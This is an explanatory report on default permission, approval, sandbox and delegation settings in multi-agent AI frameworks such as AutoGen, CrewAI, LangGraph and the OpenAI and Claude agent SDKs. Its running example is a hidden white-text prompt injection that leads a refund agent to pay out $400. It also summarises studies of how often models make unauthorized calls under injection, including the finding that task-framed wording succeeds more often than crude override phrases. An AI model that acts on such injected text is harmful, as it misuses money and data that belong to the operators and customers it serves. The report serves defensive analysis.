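# Default settings in multi-agent AI frameworks and what they show about their builders' priorities

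## What orchestration frameworks do and what counts as a default

An orchestration framework is a software library that runs one or more language-model agents, passes messages between them and executes their tool calls. An agent here is a language model with instructions and a list of functions it may use. A tool call is the model's request that the framework run one of those functions, for instance to search a database, send an email or issue a refund. Developers can write all of this code themselves, but a framework lets them create a working agent in a handful of lines and a team of agents in a few more.

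The code is short because the developer leaves most things unspecified, such as how many times an agent may act before it stops, how much a second agent learns of what the first one read, and whether a person sees a payment before it goes out. When the developer doesn't specify one of these, the framework does what its makers chose in advance, and that behavior is its default.

### The agent loop

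Nearly every framework runs the same basic cycle. The five steps in OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's Agents SDK, are typical:

1. The framework calls the current agent's model with the prepared input.
2. It inspects the model's output.
3. If the output contains tool calls, it executes them and goes round again.
4. If the model has passed the conversation to another agent, it switches to that agent and goes round again.
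5. If the output is a final answer and no tool work remains, it returns the result.

The longer Python edition of OpenAI's *Running agents*, in a copy from February 2026, adds a limit on the number of rounds, and the framework raises an error if a run exceeds it. Other makers think of agents similarly. Wang and Wu (2026), in *ag2 1.3.4*, the package page for their framework AG2, call a bare agent "just a model loop" and treat everything else as something the developer adds.

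The model requests an action by producing text in a fixed format that names a function and gives its arguments. Ordinary program code reads that text and runs the function, so code can always check first whether that particular agent may perform the action. Making this decision outside the model is called authorization. The five steps above do not include it, so a framework or a developer has to add it.

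Whatever a tool returns goes into the model's input for the next round. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email therefore all reach the model as text, and nothing in the loop forces the model to treat them differently. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text in a message or document gets a model to follow instructions its user did not give. Training makes models better at ignoring such text, but they still don't ignore it reliably.

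A single run may involve several agents and many rounds and still count as one turn in a chat. OpenAI lets the developer choose whether to show the user every item the agents generated or only the final output, which may be one sentence after a dozen tool calls.

Makers do not agree on how far the loop should run unattended. Microsoft has replaced its older framework, AutoGen, with Microsoft Agent Framework. According to a migration guide on Mintlify, a documentation host outside Microsoft, an AutoGen agent performs one round of tool calls by default, while an agent in the newer framework continues automatically. A developer who moves a program across line by line, changing only the names, therefore gets an agent that acts for longer, even though no one asked for that.

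### A refund desk

In a hypothetical online shop, three agents handle refunds. The reader agent summarises customers' emails. The planner uses the summary to decide what the shop should do. The payer has a tool named issue_refund, which takes an order number and an amount and moves real money.

A customer emails a shop to ask when a parcel will arrive. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the email also contains an instruction to refund $400 on the order, though the shop owes the customer nothing. An employee looking at the email would see only the question about the parcel, but the reader's model receives the white text in the same form as the black text.

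The shop loses the $400 only if several things happen. The reader must include the instruction in its summary or follow it directly. The planner must treat it as a legitimate request, the payer's model must produce a call to issue_refund with 400 as the amount, and the framework must execute that call. A good model may well refuse at one of these steps, but if none does, the framework's defaults determine what happens.

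### Manager, handoff and graph

Developers connect agents in three common ways, and the refund desk could use any of them.

With a manager and workers, one agent stays in charge and treats the others as tools. The manager delegates, which means it assigns a subtask to another agent and receives the result. The README of Microsoft's *AutoGen* gives a small example in which a general assistant has a mathematics expert and a chemistry expert among its tools and calls whichever suits the question. The manager's loop receives a worker's answer like any other tool result. At the refund desk, the planner would be the manager. It would call the reader, get a summary back, and then perhaps call the payer.

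In a handoff, one agent transfers control of the conversation to another and drops out. OpenAI's framework does this inside the loop by replacing the current agent and its input, then starting the next round. The reader agent would pass the conversation to the planner, and the planner would pass it to the payer, with no agent supervising the whole. The models choose when to hand off and to which agent, within the handoffs the developer has allowed.

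A fixed graph takes most of that choice away from the models. The developer lays out the steps and the connections between them in advance, and the framework follows them. Microsoft (2026) describes the workflow engine in its Agent Framework as a way to build "deterministic, repeatable processes" out of agents and ordinary functions, with conditional branches and parallel steps. The refund desk would become a chain of read, decide and pay, and the developer could add an ordinary function before the pay step to compare the amount with the order record. The models could not skip that comparison, but they would still write the text inside each step, so a poisoned summary can travel along a fixed graph as easily as through a handoff.

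Real systems mix these arrangements. AG2 offers a free-form conversation between two agents, a strict exchange of one question and one reply, a round-robin discussion among many agents, and a graph of conditional handoffs. Microsoft also offers a group chat. No arrangement alone determines whether the $400 goes out, because in all of them the payment is still a tool call that the framework executes.

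### The frameworks and their present state

AutoGen came out of Microsoft Research in 2023 and did much to popularise teams of agents. In a copy of the README from August 2026, Microsoft states that AutoGen is in maintenance mode and "will not receive new features or enhancements and is community managed going forward". When the maintainer Eric Zhu announced in Microsoft's earlier *AutoGen Update* that AutoGen would merge into a new framework, he wrote that it would still get critical bug fixes and security patches. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* quoted the company to the same effect. The project still accepts such fixes, according to the README, but now that the community manages it, it is less clear who will write them. AutoGen had more than 50,000 stars on GitHub when Zhu wrote, so many systems probably still depend on it, and its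 defaults will probably stay as they are.

According to AgentWiki, AutoGen's original creators, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, started AG2 in November 2024 by forking AutoGen 0.2.34 while Microsoft was rewriting the framework from scratch. AG2 has since split in two. AG2 Classic keeps the old design and gets only critical and security fixes, according to AG2's *Release History*, while a redesigned AG2 reached version 1.0.0 on 27 July 2026 and 1.3.4 on 22 November. The names can be confusing because programs written for AG2 Classic still import a package called autogen.

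Microsoft Agent Framework is the successor Microsoft wants everyone to use. Microsoft (2025) introduced it on 1 October 2025 to combine AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, the company's more conservative library for business software. Version 1.0 followed on 3 April 2026 for Python and .NET. The Python version had reached 1.19.0 by mid-September, according to AI Agent Store's *AI Agents News* (2026).

CrewAI is an open-source library from a company of the same name, which also sells a platform for managing agents. João Moura is the company's founder and chief executive, according to its press release *Agentic AI Reaches Tipping Point* (2026). Developers give each agent a role, a goal and a backstory and assemble the agents into a "crew". The library was at version 1.15.20 in September 2026.

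LangGraph, from the company LangChain, is the best-known framework built around graphs. It can save a snapshot of a run's state, called a checkpoint, and resume the run from it later. The company's other library, also named LangChain, offers a ready-made agent that runs on LangGraph. Both libraries reached version 1.0 in October 2025.

The remaining four are agent SDKs, which are orchestration frameworks from companies that also sell models or cloud services. Microsoft's framework belongs in this class too. The OpenAI Agents SDK dates from March 2025 and is available for Python and TypeScript. Agentpedia quotes OpenAI's description of it as a "production-ready upgrade" of Swarm, an earlier experiment. Google released its Agent Development Kit, or ADK, as open source in April 2025, with built-in support for sequences, loops and parallel teams of agents. The Claude Agent SDK gives developers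 the software behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so its agents can come with access to files and a command line. Anthropic's commercial terms govern its use, except for components with their own licence. Amazon Web Services published Strands Agents in May 2025 and added handoffs, graphs and agents-as-tools in version 1.0 that July.

### What counts as a default

A default is what a framework does when the developer has not set any option that affects the behaviour in question. The developer still has to choose a model, and normally writes instructions and supplies some tools. Testing for a default therefore means giving the framework what it needs to run, leaving the relevant options unset, and observing what it does.

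Framework makers seldom state in their announcements what happens by default. When Microsoft released version 1.0 of its Agent Framework, it wrote that all the orchestration patterns in it support human-in-the-loop approvals, which are pauses in which a person must accept or reject a proposed tool call or output. Developers can therefore build in approvals, but they can't tell from this statement whether approvals are on by default. It would be true whether the framework stopped before every payment or never stopped until a developer turned the feature on. A safety feature that stays off until a developer turns it on is an opt-in control.

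The distance between those two claims depends on which sort of default is in play, and people use the word for at least four.

The simplest kind of default is the value a parameter takes when the developer leaves it out. CrewAI's *Agents*, in a copy from June 2026, lists these values in a table. Detailed logging, for example, is off unless the developer switches it on. Approval in the OpenAI Agents SDK is a harder case. The framework can pause a run, keep its state, and let a person accept or reject a tool call, and the developer can even rewrite the message the model receives after a rejection. But OpenAI describes approvals as something that builds on top of the loop, and the loop itself executes tool calls as soon as the model produces them. The developer has to mark a tool as needing approval, so an issue_refund tool without the mark runs without review. OpenAI's own sample for the rejection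 message shows that code can prepare for a rejection without ever asking for approval. In the sample, a user asks an agent to delete the production database, and the code supplies a message for the model in case a reviewer refuses. But the agent has no tools, so no reviewer would ever be asked. The sample is only meant to show how to format the message, but a reader skimming it could easily think it included a working approval step.

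Sometimes a framework has no parameter for a check, and the check happens only if the developer writes it into the code. This is an absent control. In AG2's example for human oversight, an agent drafts a lesson plan and calls a tool to publish it, and a line in the tool's code pauses the run and asks an educator to approve. AG2 provides a way to ask, but the developer has to write that line, and without it the tool publishes immediately. A table of parameters would not show this, because the pattern has no approval setting.

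A parameter can also still exist after the control it set has been removed. CrewAI's June table lists "safe" as the default mode for running code, which meant running it inside a Docker container, an isolated environment. Later on the same page, CrewAI warns that the parameter is deprecated, that the tool it governed no longer exists, and that developers should use an outside sandbox service instead. Anyone who compared frameworks from such tables would credit CrewAI with a cautious default that no longer has any effect.

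Official sample code is a third source of defaults in practice, because developers start by copying it. Its settings often differ from the values that apply when a developer leaves them out. AutoGen's limit on rounds of tool calls is one if omitted, but the README sets it to ten in both its web-browsing example and its two-expert example. A guide hosted on Mintlify for developers leaving Semantic Kernel explains that its samples never require approval for tools, that this is only for brevity, and that in production any tool that performs actions should always require approval. This is sound advice, but developers who copy the samples unchanged get tools that run without approval.

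The hardest case of this kind is the Claude Agent SDK. According to its permissions guide, the SDK checks each tool call against rules that forbid tools, then a general permission mode, then rules that allow tools. Only calls that these checks leave undecided reach canUseTool, a function written by the developer that can ask a person for approval. The sample agent in the official quickstart, which finds and fixes bugs, uses a mode that approves file edits automatically, as a comment on that line explains. Suppose a developer copies the sample and adds a canUseTool function to review each edit. The function never runs, even after the developer deletes the line that sets the permission mode, because the sample also names the editing tool in a list called allowed_tools, and the SDK automatically approves any tool on that list. The comment beside the list, "Tools Claude can use", doesn't say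 so. The framework supports approval and the developer has written the function for it, but nobody is asked. If the same developer built the refund desk and put issue_refund on the list, the agent would send the $400 without asking anyone.

Sample code can also be stricter than the framework. In AG2's example of a conversation between two agents, each agent replies to every message it receives, and the channel between them never closes on its own. The sample code limits the conversation to four messages and then closes the channel. Developers who write their own code from scratch don't get these restrictions unless they add them.

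Finally, some settings come from templates. Several frameworks have a command that generates a starter project, and the generated files contain settings that the developer did not choose and may never read. These are not defaults by the exact test, since the project specifies them, but they determine the behaviour a beginner gets. In a harmless example, the project code in CrewAI's guide turns on detailed logging for both agents, although the omitted value is off. A template for refund desks that switched on a human approval step for issue_refund would be less harmless. Everyone who began from the template would get the question about the $400, while everyone who wrote the agent by hand would not, even with the same version of the framework. If the makers later change an omitted value, programs that omit it also change at the next upgrade, while a generated project keeps the value written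 in its files.

The four kinds of default also differ as evidence of what a framework's builders wanted. Somebody chose the value that applies when a user leaves a setting out, but a control may be missing only because nobody has built it yet.

Descriptions of framework defaults go out of date quickly. AG2 put out eighteen releases between 27 July and 22 November 2026. CrewAI's table from June shows caching of tool results as on by default, but by September CrewAI's changelog listed the change to opt-in caching among the bug fixes in version 1.15.3. A developer who upgraded from 1.15.2 would have got the new behaviour without changing their own code. A claim about any framework's defaults can therefore be checked only if it comes with a version and a date.

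## What an agent may do when no permissions are configured

Whether the payer at the refund desk can send out the $400 depends partly on whether it has the issue_refund tool. If it does, a check outside the model may decide whether this refund, for this amount and this customer, should go ahead. If any agent at the desk can write and run code, it also matters where that code runs, because a program on the shop's own server can reach things that nobody listed as a tool. The defaults for tool access, approval and where code runs differ a lot, though people tend to group them all as "permissions".

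### Holding a tool and being allowed to use it

Frameworks mostly restrict which tools an agent has by default. According to CrewAI's documentation from June 2026, an agent's tool list is empty and delegation is off by default, so an agent created with only a role, a goal and a backstory can only write text. The Claude Agent SDK is an exception. Its agents start with file and command-line tools and, according to Anthropic, keep them even if the developer leaves them off the allowed_tools list.

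Most frameworks check very little once an agent holds a tool. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes "capability gating", the list of tools an agent holds, from per-call authorization, which decides whether to allow a specific call with its actual arguments. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, read the public source code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex 0.14.23 (another orchestration framework) and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which gives agents payment tools. All of them had capability gating, but by default none had a check on argument values that would block any call it could not approve.

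LangGraph looks up the requested name among the agent's tools, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the function. The check can reject an amount that isn't a number, but not a number that is the wrong amount. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value does not reliably stop it. Stripe's toolkit also restricts the agent to a fixed list of actions and to what the shop's Stripe key allows. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies. Stripe's remote server, which Mellafe Zuvic did not audit, may check more.

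To show the gap in running code, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool that changes a merchant's payout account, connected it to a mock merchant system, and fed in a fixed tool call naming an attacker's account. LangChain changed the account. Because the call was fixed, the test shows what the framework does with a bad call, not how often a model would make one.

Microsoft Agent Framework similarly leaves the decision to the developer. According to Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, the developer marks each tool that needs approval, and the framework runs the others without it.

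At the refund desk, every default check passes because the payer's tool list includes issue_refund, the order number is genuine, and the amount, 400, is a number. No code outside the model compares the amount with the order or checks whether the shop owes the customer anything. The tool list still provides some protection. If the reader agent tried to call issue_refund itself, the call would fail because the tool isn't on its list, so the hidden instruction also has to get through the planner and the payer.

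### How often a model makes the bad call

The shop loses no money from a missing check if the payer's model never attempts an improper refund. Mellafe Zuvic measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized action when an injected instruction presented it as part of the user's task. The average was 60% for twelve cheaper models, the kind a company might use for high volumes of routine work, and 19% for fifteen flagship models. Individual rates ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini.

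The wording of the injection mattered a great deal. In a separate comparison, GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of trials when the injected text crudely demanded it and in 100% when the text made it seem necessary for the task. Mistral Large's rate rose from 3% to 46%. So an attacker at the shop would do better to write that the parcel's status can't be updated until a $400 refund clears than to write "ignore your instructions". These figures count attempts in one author's single-turn sandbox scenarios, so they are a poor guide to how often a real shop would lose money.

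*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern inside complete frameworks. It tested LangChain 1.2.17, LangGraph 1.1.10, AutoGen 0.7.5 and OpenClaw 2026.6.11, an open-source agent framework, all with GPT-4o mini. In one experiment, the agent had to summarise a project report and also had a tool, not needed for the task, that could read a secret file. Three cruder prompt injections failed in all four frameworks. A fourth, which presented the secret file as necessary for a complete summary, got the agents in LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw to open it, but not the agent in AutoGen. None of the three agents that opened the file repeated the secret in the final answer.

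In another experiment, the agents had tools for reading, encoding and writing files, and their only authorized task was to summarise a deployment report. An injected instruction got the agents in all four frameworks to read a protected file. The developer had deliberately given them every tool they used, but no rule limited the use of those tools to the task.

GPT-4o mini is an old and cheap model, so a developer using a current flagship would probably see far fewer of these calls. The frameworks would still execute any that the model made.

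The checks that Lazer and colleagues added worked, at least when they ran at the right moment. With a path check, or a sandbox in OpenClaw's case, every framework blocked a crafted file path that led outside the permitted folder. But when the researchers redirected a link from a harmless file to a private one after it was validated and before the agent read it, all four frameworks returned the private file. A refund check has the same weakness if it runs when the planner decides and the amount can still change before the payer acts.

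### What a check on the refund would need

Mellafe Zuvic also built a control, ScopeGate, that sits between the model and the tools. It consults a policy written by the operator and takes these steps:

1. It denies the call unless the policy lists the tool.
2. It denies the call if a restricted argument, such as a destination account, has a value outside the approved set.
3. For payments, it denies the call unless the amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
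4. Where the policy requires one, it demands a key from trusted code that prevents the same payment from going out twice.
5. It allows the call only if every step succeeds, and any error counts as a denial.

The policy must not come from a model's output at any stage, since an injection that corrupts the call could then corrupt the policy too. The details are easy to get wrong. An early version of ScopeGate let through an amount of NaN ("not a number") because checking whether NaN is greater than the ceiling returns false. After the fix, ScopeGate blocked all 48 of Mellafe Zuvic's prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. It also let through the ten legitimate calls in a control test. An attacker with more time might still find a way past it.

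ScopeGate would not necessarily stop the $400 refund, which is for a real order from a real customer, through a tool the policy lists. A $500 ceiling would allow the refund, and a $100 ceiling would block it along with a legitimate refund of $150. To catch this case reliably, the check has to compare the amount with what the shop owes on that order according to its records. No framework can do this out of the box because the records belong to the shop. A framework can only provide a place for the comparison and a default behavior for when the developer leaves it empty.

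### Where generated code runs

Some tools are much broader than issue_refund. A shell tool runs any command the model writes, and a code tool runs any program. If the shop's payment key is stored in an environment variable on the server, a reader agent with an unrestricted shell there could print the key and contact the payment provider directly, even without access to issue_refund. A carefully chosen tool list therefore does little to limit an agent if one of the tools is a shell running on the host, the machine that runs the framework. The usual protection is to run the commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container.

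AG2 has opposite defaults for two closely related tools. According to AG2's *Sandbox Shell Tool*, the tool it describes has no sandbox when used with no arguments. In the redesigned AG2 (version 1.x, since July 2026), it runs commands on the host, starting in a temporary folder, with every command allowed and a limit of 60 seconds each. Lists of allowed or blocked commands and a read-only mode are opt-in. A block list can be bypassed because a permitted program can start a blocked one. AG2 tells developers to set restrictions or use an isolated environment before exposing the tool to untrusted prompts.

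The companion tool for running code has different defaults. According to AG2's *Code Execution*, it has no default environment, so the developer must supply one before the tool can run anything. If the developer picks AG2's Docker option, the container by default has no network access and at most 512 MB of memory.

Whether AutoGen isolates the code it runs by default can depend on the machine. Microsoft's *Code execution in docker* (2024) announced that Docker had become the default for AutoGen's code-running agents in version 0.2.8. For the later, rewritten AutoGen, Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors* describes a function that creates a default code runner, which uses Docker if it is available and otherwise runs the code on the host with a warning. The same program can therefore run code in isolation on a developer's laptop but directly on a server where nobody installed Docker, and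 the warning only helps if someone reads it. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing the Docker runner explicitly, as Microsoft does in its example of a code-running agent.

Amazon's Strands Agents runs shell and file tools on the host unless the developer configures a sandbox. Strands Agents' *Sandbox* describes unrestricted access to the host as "a serious security risk", and the framework's makers warn that without a sandbox, shell commands have the full permissions of the process that runs the agent. TypeScript developers can explicitly turn the sandbox off so that their programs behave the same way if the default ever changes, which suggests that the makers have at least considered changing it. Configuring a sandbox also automatically gives the agent a shell tool and a file editor inside it.

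The other frameworks mostly leave this to the developer. CrewAI no longer has a built-in code tool. Lazer and colleagues list LangChain as having no mandatory sandbox, and how isolated LangChain and LangGraph are depends on where the developer runs them.

Microsoft Agent Framework has an optional feature, CodeAct, in which the model writes a short program and the framework runs it in a sandbox. But according to Microsoft, tools that the program calls still run in the host process. If the program called issue_refund, the sandbox would not prevent the $400 refund.

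### Defaults that block until someone approves

The Claude Agent SDK has the strictest default for tool calls among these frameworks. With Claude Code v2.1.302 or later, a run with no permission mode set starts in a mode called "default". Claude Code then denies any call that needs approval unless a rule, a hook, a callback or another approval tool accepts it. Anthropic says some calls still run without approval, including read-only shell commands, file reads inside the working folder and the tool that starts a subagent. A developer who configures nothing therefore gets an agent that can read a project's files but can't edit them. Calls to a custom issue_refund tool should also fail until the developer sets up a way to approve them.

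This became uniform only recently. According to Anthropic, some SDK runs before v2.1.302 could start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions and can approve them. This could happen when a run did not fetch Anthropic's feature flags, for instance because the developer had turned off telemetry. A developer would find it hard to guess that a privacy setting could change which actions an agent may take.

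The SDK's allowed list also can't limit refunds by amount or customer, so adding the refund tool to it lifts the default restriction for all refunds. To check each refund against the order, the developer has to write a hook, which is code that runs before the call and can deny it even if the other settings allow it.

In Strands Agents' older Python tools package, tools that changed files or ran commands also asked the user to confirm first, unless the developer set a variable called BYPASS_TOOL_CONSENT. Strands Agents' *Migrate from the community tools package*, which dates from after 30 September 2026, describes replacement tools that have no such prompt, so developers who want one must add it through a hook. Changing the imports is therefore enough to remove the prompt. Strands says that most of these migrations are simple import changes, but also that the new tools are not exact equivalents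 and that developers should check the differences.

Other changes in the same migration made Strands stricter. The old tool for connecting to external tool servers let the model supply its own command or address, while the new one connects only to servers the developer has listed. Strands also dropped a tool that let the model load arbitrary files as new tools. For Amazon's cloud services, it replaced the confirmation prompt with the cloud's own access-control system, which is proper authorization because it applies regardless of what the model requests. But Strands also became less strict by replacing two tools with the general shell. One was a calculator that accepted only approved kinds of expression. The other masked secrets in environment variables, which developers must now do themselves.

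### What sub-agents inherit

Permissions are harder to track when one agent creates others. In the new Strands Agents tools, a sub-agent inherits its parent's model and tools by default, as does every member of a swarm, a group of agents that hand work to one another. If the planner had issue_refund and created the reader as a sub-agent, the reader would also have issue_refund while reading a stranger's email. The hidden instruction could then lead the reader to issue a refund without going through another agent. Developers can prevent this by giving sub-agents fewer tools.

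The Claude Agent SDK also passes down permission modes. If the main session runs in the mode that bypasses approval, its subagents do too, and Anthropic warns that this gives them full, autonomous access to the system. Since at least v2.1.267, a developer can't let a subagent bypass approval when the main session runs in default mode.

Agents may also share credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Many of these are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. If the function behind issue_refund uses a key that can refund any order in the shop, the payer can in effect refund any order, even if its instructions describe a narrower job. If the planner passes the same key to every agent it creates, an attacker who takes over any one of them can access everything the key opens.

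### *Delegation Without Trust*

The most systematic attempt to measure this problem is Dantuluri and Sundi's *Delegation Without Trust* (31 August 2026). They assume that an attacker fully controls what the model writes. They consider a system well governed only if such an agent can't exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it, can't use a stolen credential from elsewhere, and leaves a record of who authorized what.

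They consider four threats:

- **Confused deputy:** an agent uses authority it legitimately holds for an attacker's purpose. The payer sending the $400 is an example.
- **Token theft:** an attacker copies a credential and uses it from somewhere else.
- **Privilege escalation:** injected text gets an agent to obtain or use permissions its task doesn't require.
- **Compromised sub-agent:** an attacker takes over a sub-agent whose authority is broader than its task.

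From these they derive eight requirements, R1 to R8. The last column of the table gives their assessment of the authorization rules in the 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and servers.

| Requirement | What it demands | Threats it addresses | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Delegation chain | Cryptography traces each agent's authority back to a person's grant | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent | Partial |
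| R2 Narrowing | Each delegation can reduce authority but never widen it | Confused deputy, escalation, compromised sub-agent | No |
| R3 Bound credentials | A credential works only for the program that received it | Token theft | Partial |
| R4 Short lifetimes | Credentials expire quickly | Token theft, escalation | Yes |
| R5 Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Token theft | Partial |
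| R6 Revocation | Withdrawn authority stops working promptly everywhere | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent | Partial |
| R7 Audit | A tamper-evident log ties each action to its delegation chain | All, after the fact | No |
| R8 Enforcement outside the model | Infrastructure decides on access, never the model | All | Partial |

LangGraph 1.2.10, CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5 supply none of the eight by default, and Dantuluri and Sundi rate all three as vulnerable to all four threats. They rate MCP somewhat better, as partially protected against token theft, because each credential names the server it is for. The paper is not quite consistent about MCP. Its second table, which compares existing security standards, lists MCP as having no rotation or revocation and partial audit.

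The second table covers nine standards, none of which meets all eight requirements. Some can record who delegated to whom, others can produce credentials whose permissions can only be narrowed, and others can tie a credential to one program. According to the paper, nobody has combined these into a standard way for one agent to delegate to another.

The researchers built a broker in about 160 lines of Python to show that it could be done. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived credential that covers only the subtask and works only for the receiving agent. Every tool call then passes through the broker, which checks the credential without consulting a model. In their tests, the broker blocked all four threats, withstood eleven attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged credentials. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared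 with the time a model takes to answer.

Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. When agents passed one broad credential along unchanged, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions every time. With the broker, it could reach an average of 1.5.

Both numbers follow almost directly from the simulation's design. A credential that opens everything reaches everything, and 1.5 is the average size of the generated subtasks. The paper says the ratio matters less than what determines reach, which is the size of the task under the broker and the size of the organisation under a shared credential. That seems right, but it is closer to reasoning than to measurement, and it doesn't describe any of the three frameworks. The paper calls its shared-credential set-up common practice without counting how many real systems use it.

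The evidence about the frameworks is fairly thin. The authors ran only LangGraph, with a scripted agent in place of a model. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP they read the specification. Using a script is less of a limitation than the lack of integration testing, because the question is what LangGraph does with a bad call, not whether a model makes one. They have not connected the broker to any of these frameworks or tested the whole system with a live model. They also have not released its code, so outsiders can't rerun the tests. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells an authorization product for agents, and several of the eight requirements describe what such a product supplies. Still, Mellafe Zuvic independently reached the same conclusion about LangGraph, so that part of the finding looks solid.

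Dantuluri and Sundi concede that, of these libraries, "none claims to be an authorization system". Mellafe Zuvic likewise describes the gaps as documented design choices and doesn't report them as vulnerabilities. A score of zero out of eight is less damning than it sounds, because few people would expect a Python library for running agents to rotate a company's keys. Companies often have other systems for that, and LangGraph's makers can't know a shop's refund policy.

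The reply works well for most of the list but less well for R8. A framework can leave the policy to the developer and still refuse to run a consequential tool until the developer sets one. The Claude Agent SDK does roughly this for calls that need approval, and AG2's code tool won't run until the developer has chosen an environment. In LangGraph 1.2.10, CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, a payer that has issue_refund can use it immediately. Unless the developer has put a check before the payment or inside the function, only the model can prevent the white text from triggering the $400 payment.

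## What one agent accepts from another

The payer's model may have little reason to refuse the $400 refund, because the white text can reach it in another agent's words. Suppose the reader summarises the email as "Customer asks when the parcel will arrive. A refund of $400 is due on the order." The planner accepts the summary and tells the payer to issue the refund. The payer receives an ordinary message from another agent, with no mention of the email.

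In practice, one agent trusts another if it acts on the other's messages without any check on who sent them, what authority the sender had or where the content came from. A developer can create this trust without deciding to, by connecting two agents and adding no checks between them.

### Identity, authorization and provenance

Lazer and colleagues divide the problem into three parts. The first is identity, meaning who is making a request and whether anything has verified that. At the refund desk, an identity check would show whether the message to the payer came from the planner or from a line in a customer's email that begins "Planner:".

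The second is authorization, or what the sender may ask for. The shop might let the planner order refunds, but not for more than the shop owes the customer.

They call the third part trust propagation. It concerns whether the receiver can still tell whose authority a request rests on and where its information came from (its provenance) after other agents have passed it along. A provenance check at the shop would show that the $400 figure came from a customer's email, not the order records.

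An identity check would pass, because the planner did send the message. An authorization check that covered only whether the planner may order refunds would pass too. To catch the problem, the shop has to know where the $400 figure came from or compare it with what it owes.

An agent's name doesn't establish who sent a message, what the sender may order, or where a claim came from. AutoGen gives agents explicit IDs, LangGraph has named nodes and thread IDs, and OpenClaw identifies agents and sessions, but Lazer and colleagues point out that such labels don't necessarily verify identity. Inside a single program, the framework's code usually knows which agent produced a message. The receiving model relies mostly on text, where a sender's name can look much the same whether the framework put it there or a customer typed it. Even a genuine name doesn't define what the agent may order. And when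 an agent that reads customer messages repeats a customer's claim, the claim arrives under that agent's name.

### What travels between agents

In an AutoGen group chat, the agents share one conversation. After an agent's turn, the framework sends its message to the other participants under the agent's name, and the next agent's model reads the conversation so far. The payer would see the reader's summary as well as the planner's decision, and also the email if the developer had posted it as the opening message.

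LangGraph agents communicate through shared state, a set of fields that the developer defines. Each step in the graph reads the state and returns changes, which the framework merges before running the next step. The reader agent might fill in a field called summary, and the planner might enter 400 in a field called refund_amount, which the payer then reads. The state doesn't record that the number came from an email unless the developer has added a field for that. But because the number is in a named field, ordinary code can easily find it and compare it with the order.

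Even a truthful message from a correctly identified agent can mislead. In the test with the redirected file link, Lazer and colleagues' AutoGen version used one agent to validate the path and a second to read the file, and the first sent the second a record of its approval. Their LangGraph version kept the approval in the shared state. In both, the approval was correct when given but out of date by the time the second step relied on it.

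According to CrewAI, when a crew's tasks run in order, the framework automatically passes each task's output to the next, but the developer can use the `context` parameter to choose other earlier outputs instead. The output is plain text unless the developer asks for a structured format. If each agent at the refund desk had one task, the payer would receive its task along with whatever the planner wrote.

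The other way is delegation. CrewAI's *Collaboration* explains that an agent with delegation turned on gets two extra tools, one for assigning work to a coworker and one for asking a coworker a question. Each takes three pieces of text, which for an assignment are the task, some context and the coworker's name. The planner might write "Issue a $400 refund", "The refund is due on the order" and "Payer". There is no field for the sender's authority or the source of the facts. The payer learns about the reasons for the refund only from what the planner's model wrote as context.

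A handoff in the OpenAI Agents SDK passes on much more. It works as follows:

1. The developer lists the agents to which the current agent may hand off. The framework presents each one to the model as a tool, such as transfer_to_refund_agent.
2. The model calls that tool. The developer can require it to supply some data, such as a reason for an escalation. The framework checks the form of that data and gives it to a function the developer wrote.
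3. The framework answers the call with a short message that contains only the new agent's name.
4. The new agent takes over and receives the conversation history.

OpenAI's *Handoffs* guide describes a handoff as though the new agent takes over the conversation and sees everything that came before. The code reference page of the same title lists this history as the input from before the run started, the items agents generated in earlier turns, and the items from the current turn, including the call that triggered the handoff. The transfer message doesn't state what the new agent has permission to do. If the paying agent has the issue_refund tool, it can use it based on anything in the history.

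Developers can also use one agent as a tool of another, which OpenAI recommends when a manager should stay in control and the specialist has a bounded task. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* presents this mainly as a choice about which agent is responsible for the reply to the user, but it also affects what the specialist reads, because the manager's model writes the specialist's input, much as in CrewAI's delegation. The guide advises starting with one agent and adding others only when they clearly improve something, such as the isolation of capabilities or policies. In a refund desk with a single agent, no agent would have to rely on another's messages, but the agent that read strangers' emails could also call issue_refund.

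It isn't obvious whether a payer is safer with the full history or a summary. The full history exposes its model directly to the white text, which gives the attacker another chance to manipulate it. But a careful model could also use that history to detect that the only mention of a refund is in the customer's email. A summary removes the attacker's exact wording and most of the clues about where the claim came from. Passing on the full history also saves customers from having to explain their problem again.

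### Present defaults for history and delegation

| Framework | Version and date | What happens if the developer sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | Version 1.15.11, mid-2026 | Agents can't delegate |
| CrewAI | Documentation of 25 November 2026 | The output of one task goes to the next |
| OpenAI Agents SDK for Python | Version 0.13.0, 23 March 2026 | After a handoff, the next agent sees the entire conversation |

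In AutoGen and LangGraph, what the next agent reads depends more on the kind of team or state the developer builds than on any single setting.

CrewAI takes the cautious approach of leaving delegation off by default, but its documentation could easily mislead a developer. *Customize Agents* lists the default as off, yet its example under the heading "Disabling Delegation for an Agent" turns delegation on. *Sequential Processes*, for version 1.15.20, says that agents can delegate if the developer has enabled it, then says that the feature "is automatically set up when there are multiple agents in the crew". Someone who read only the second statement might think that every crew has delegation.

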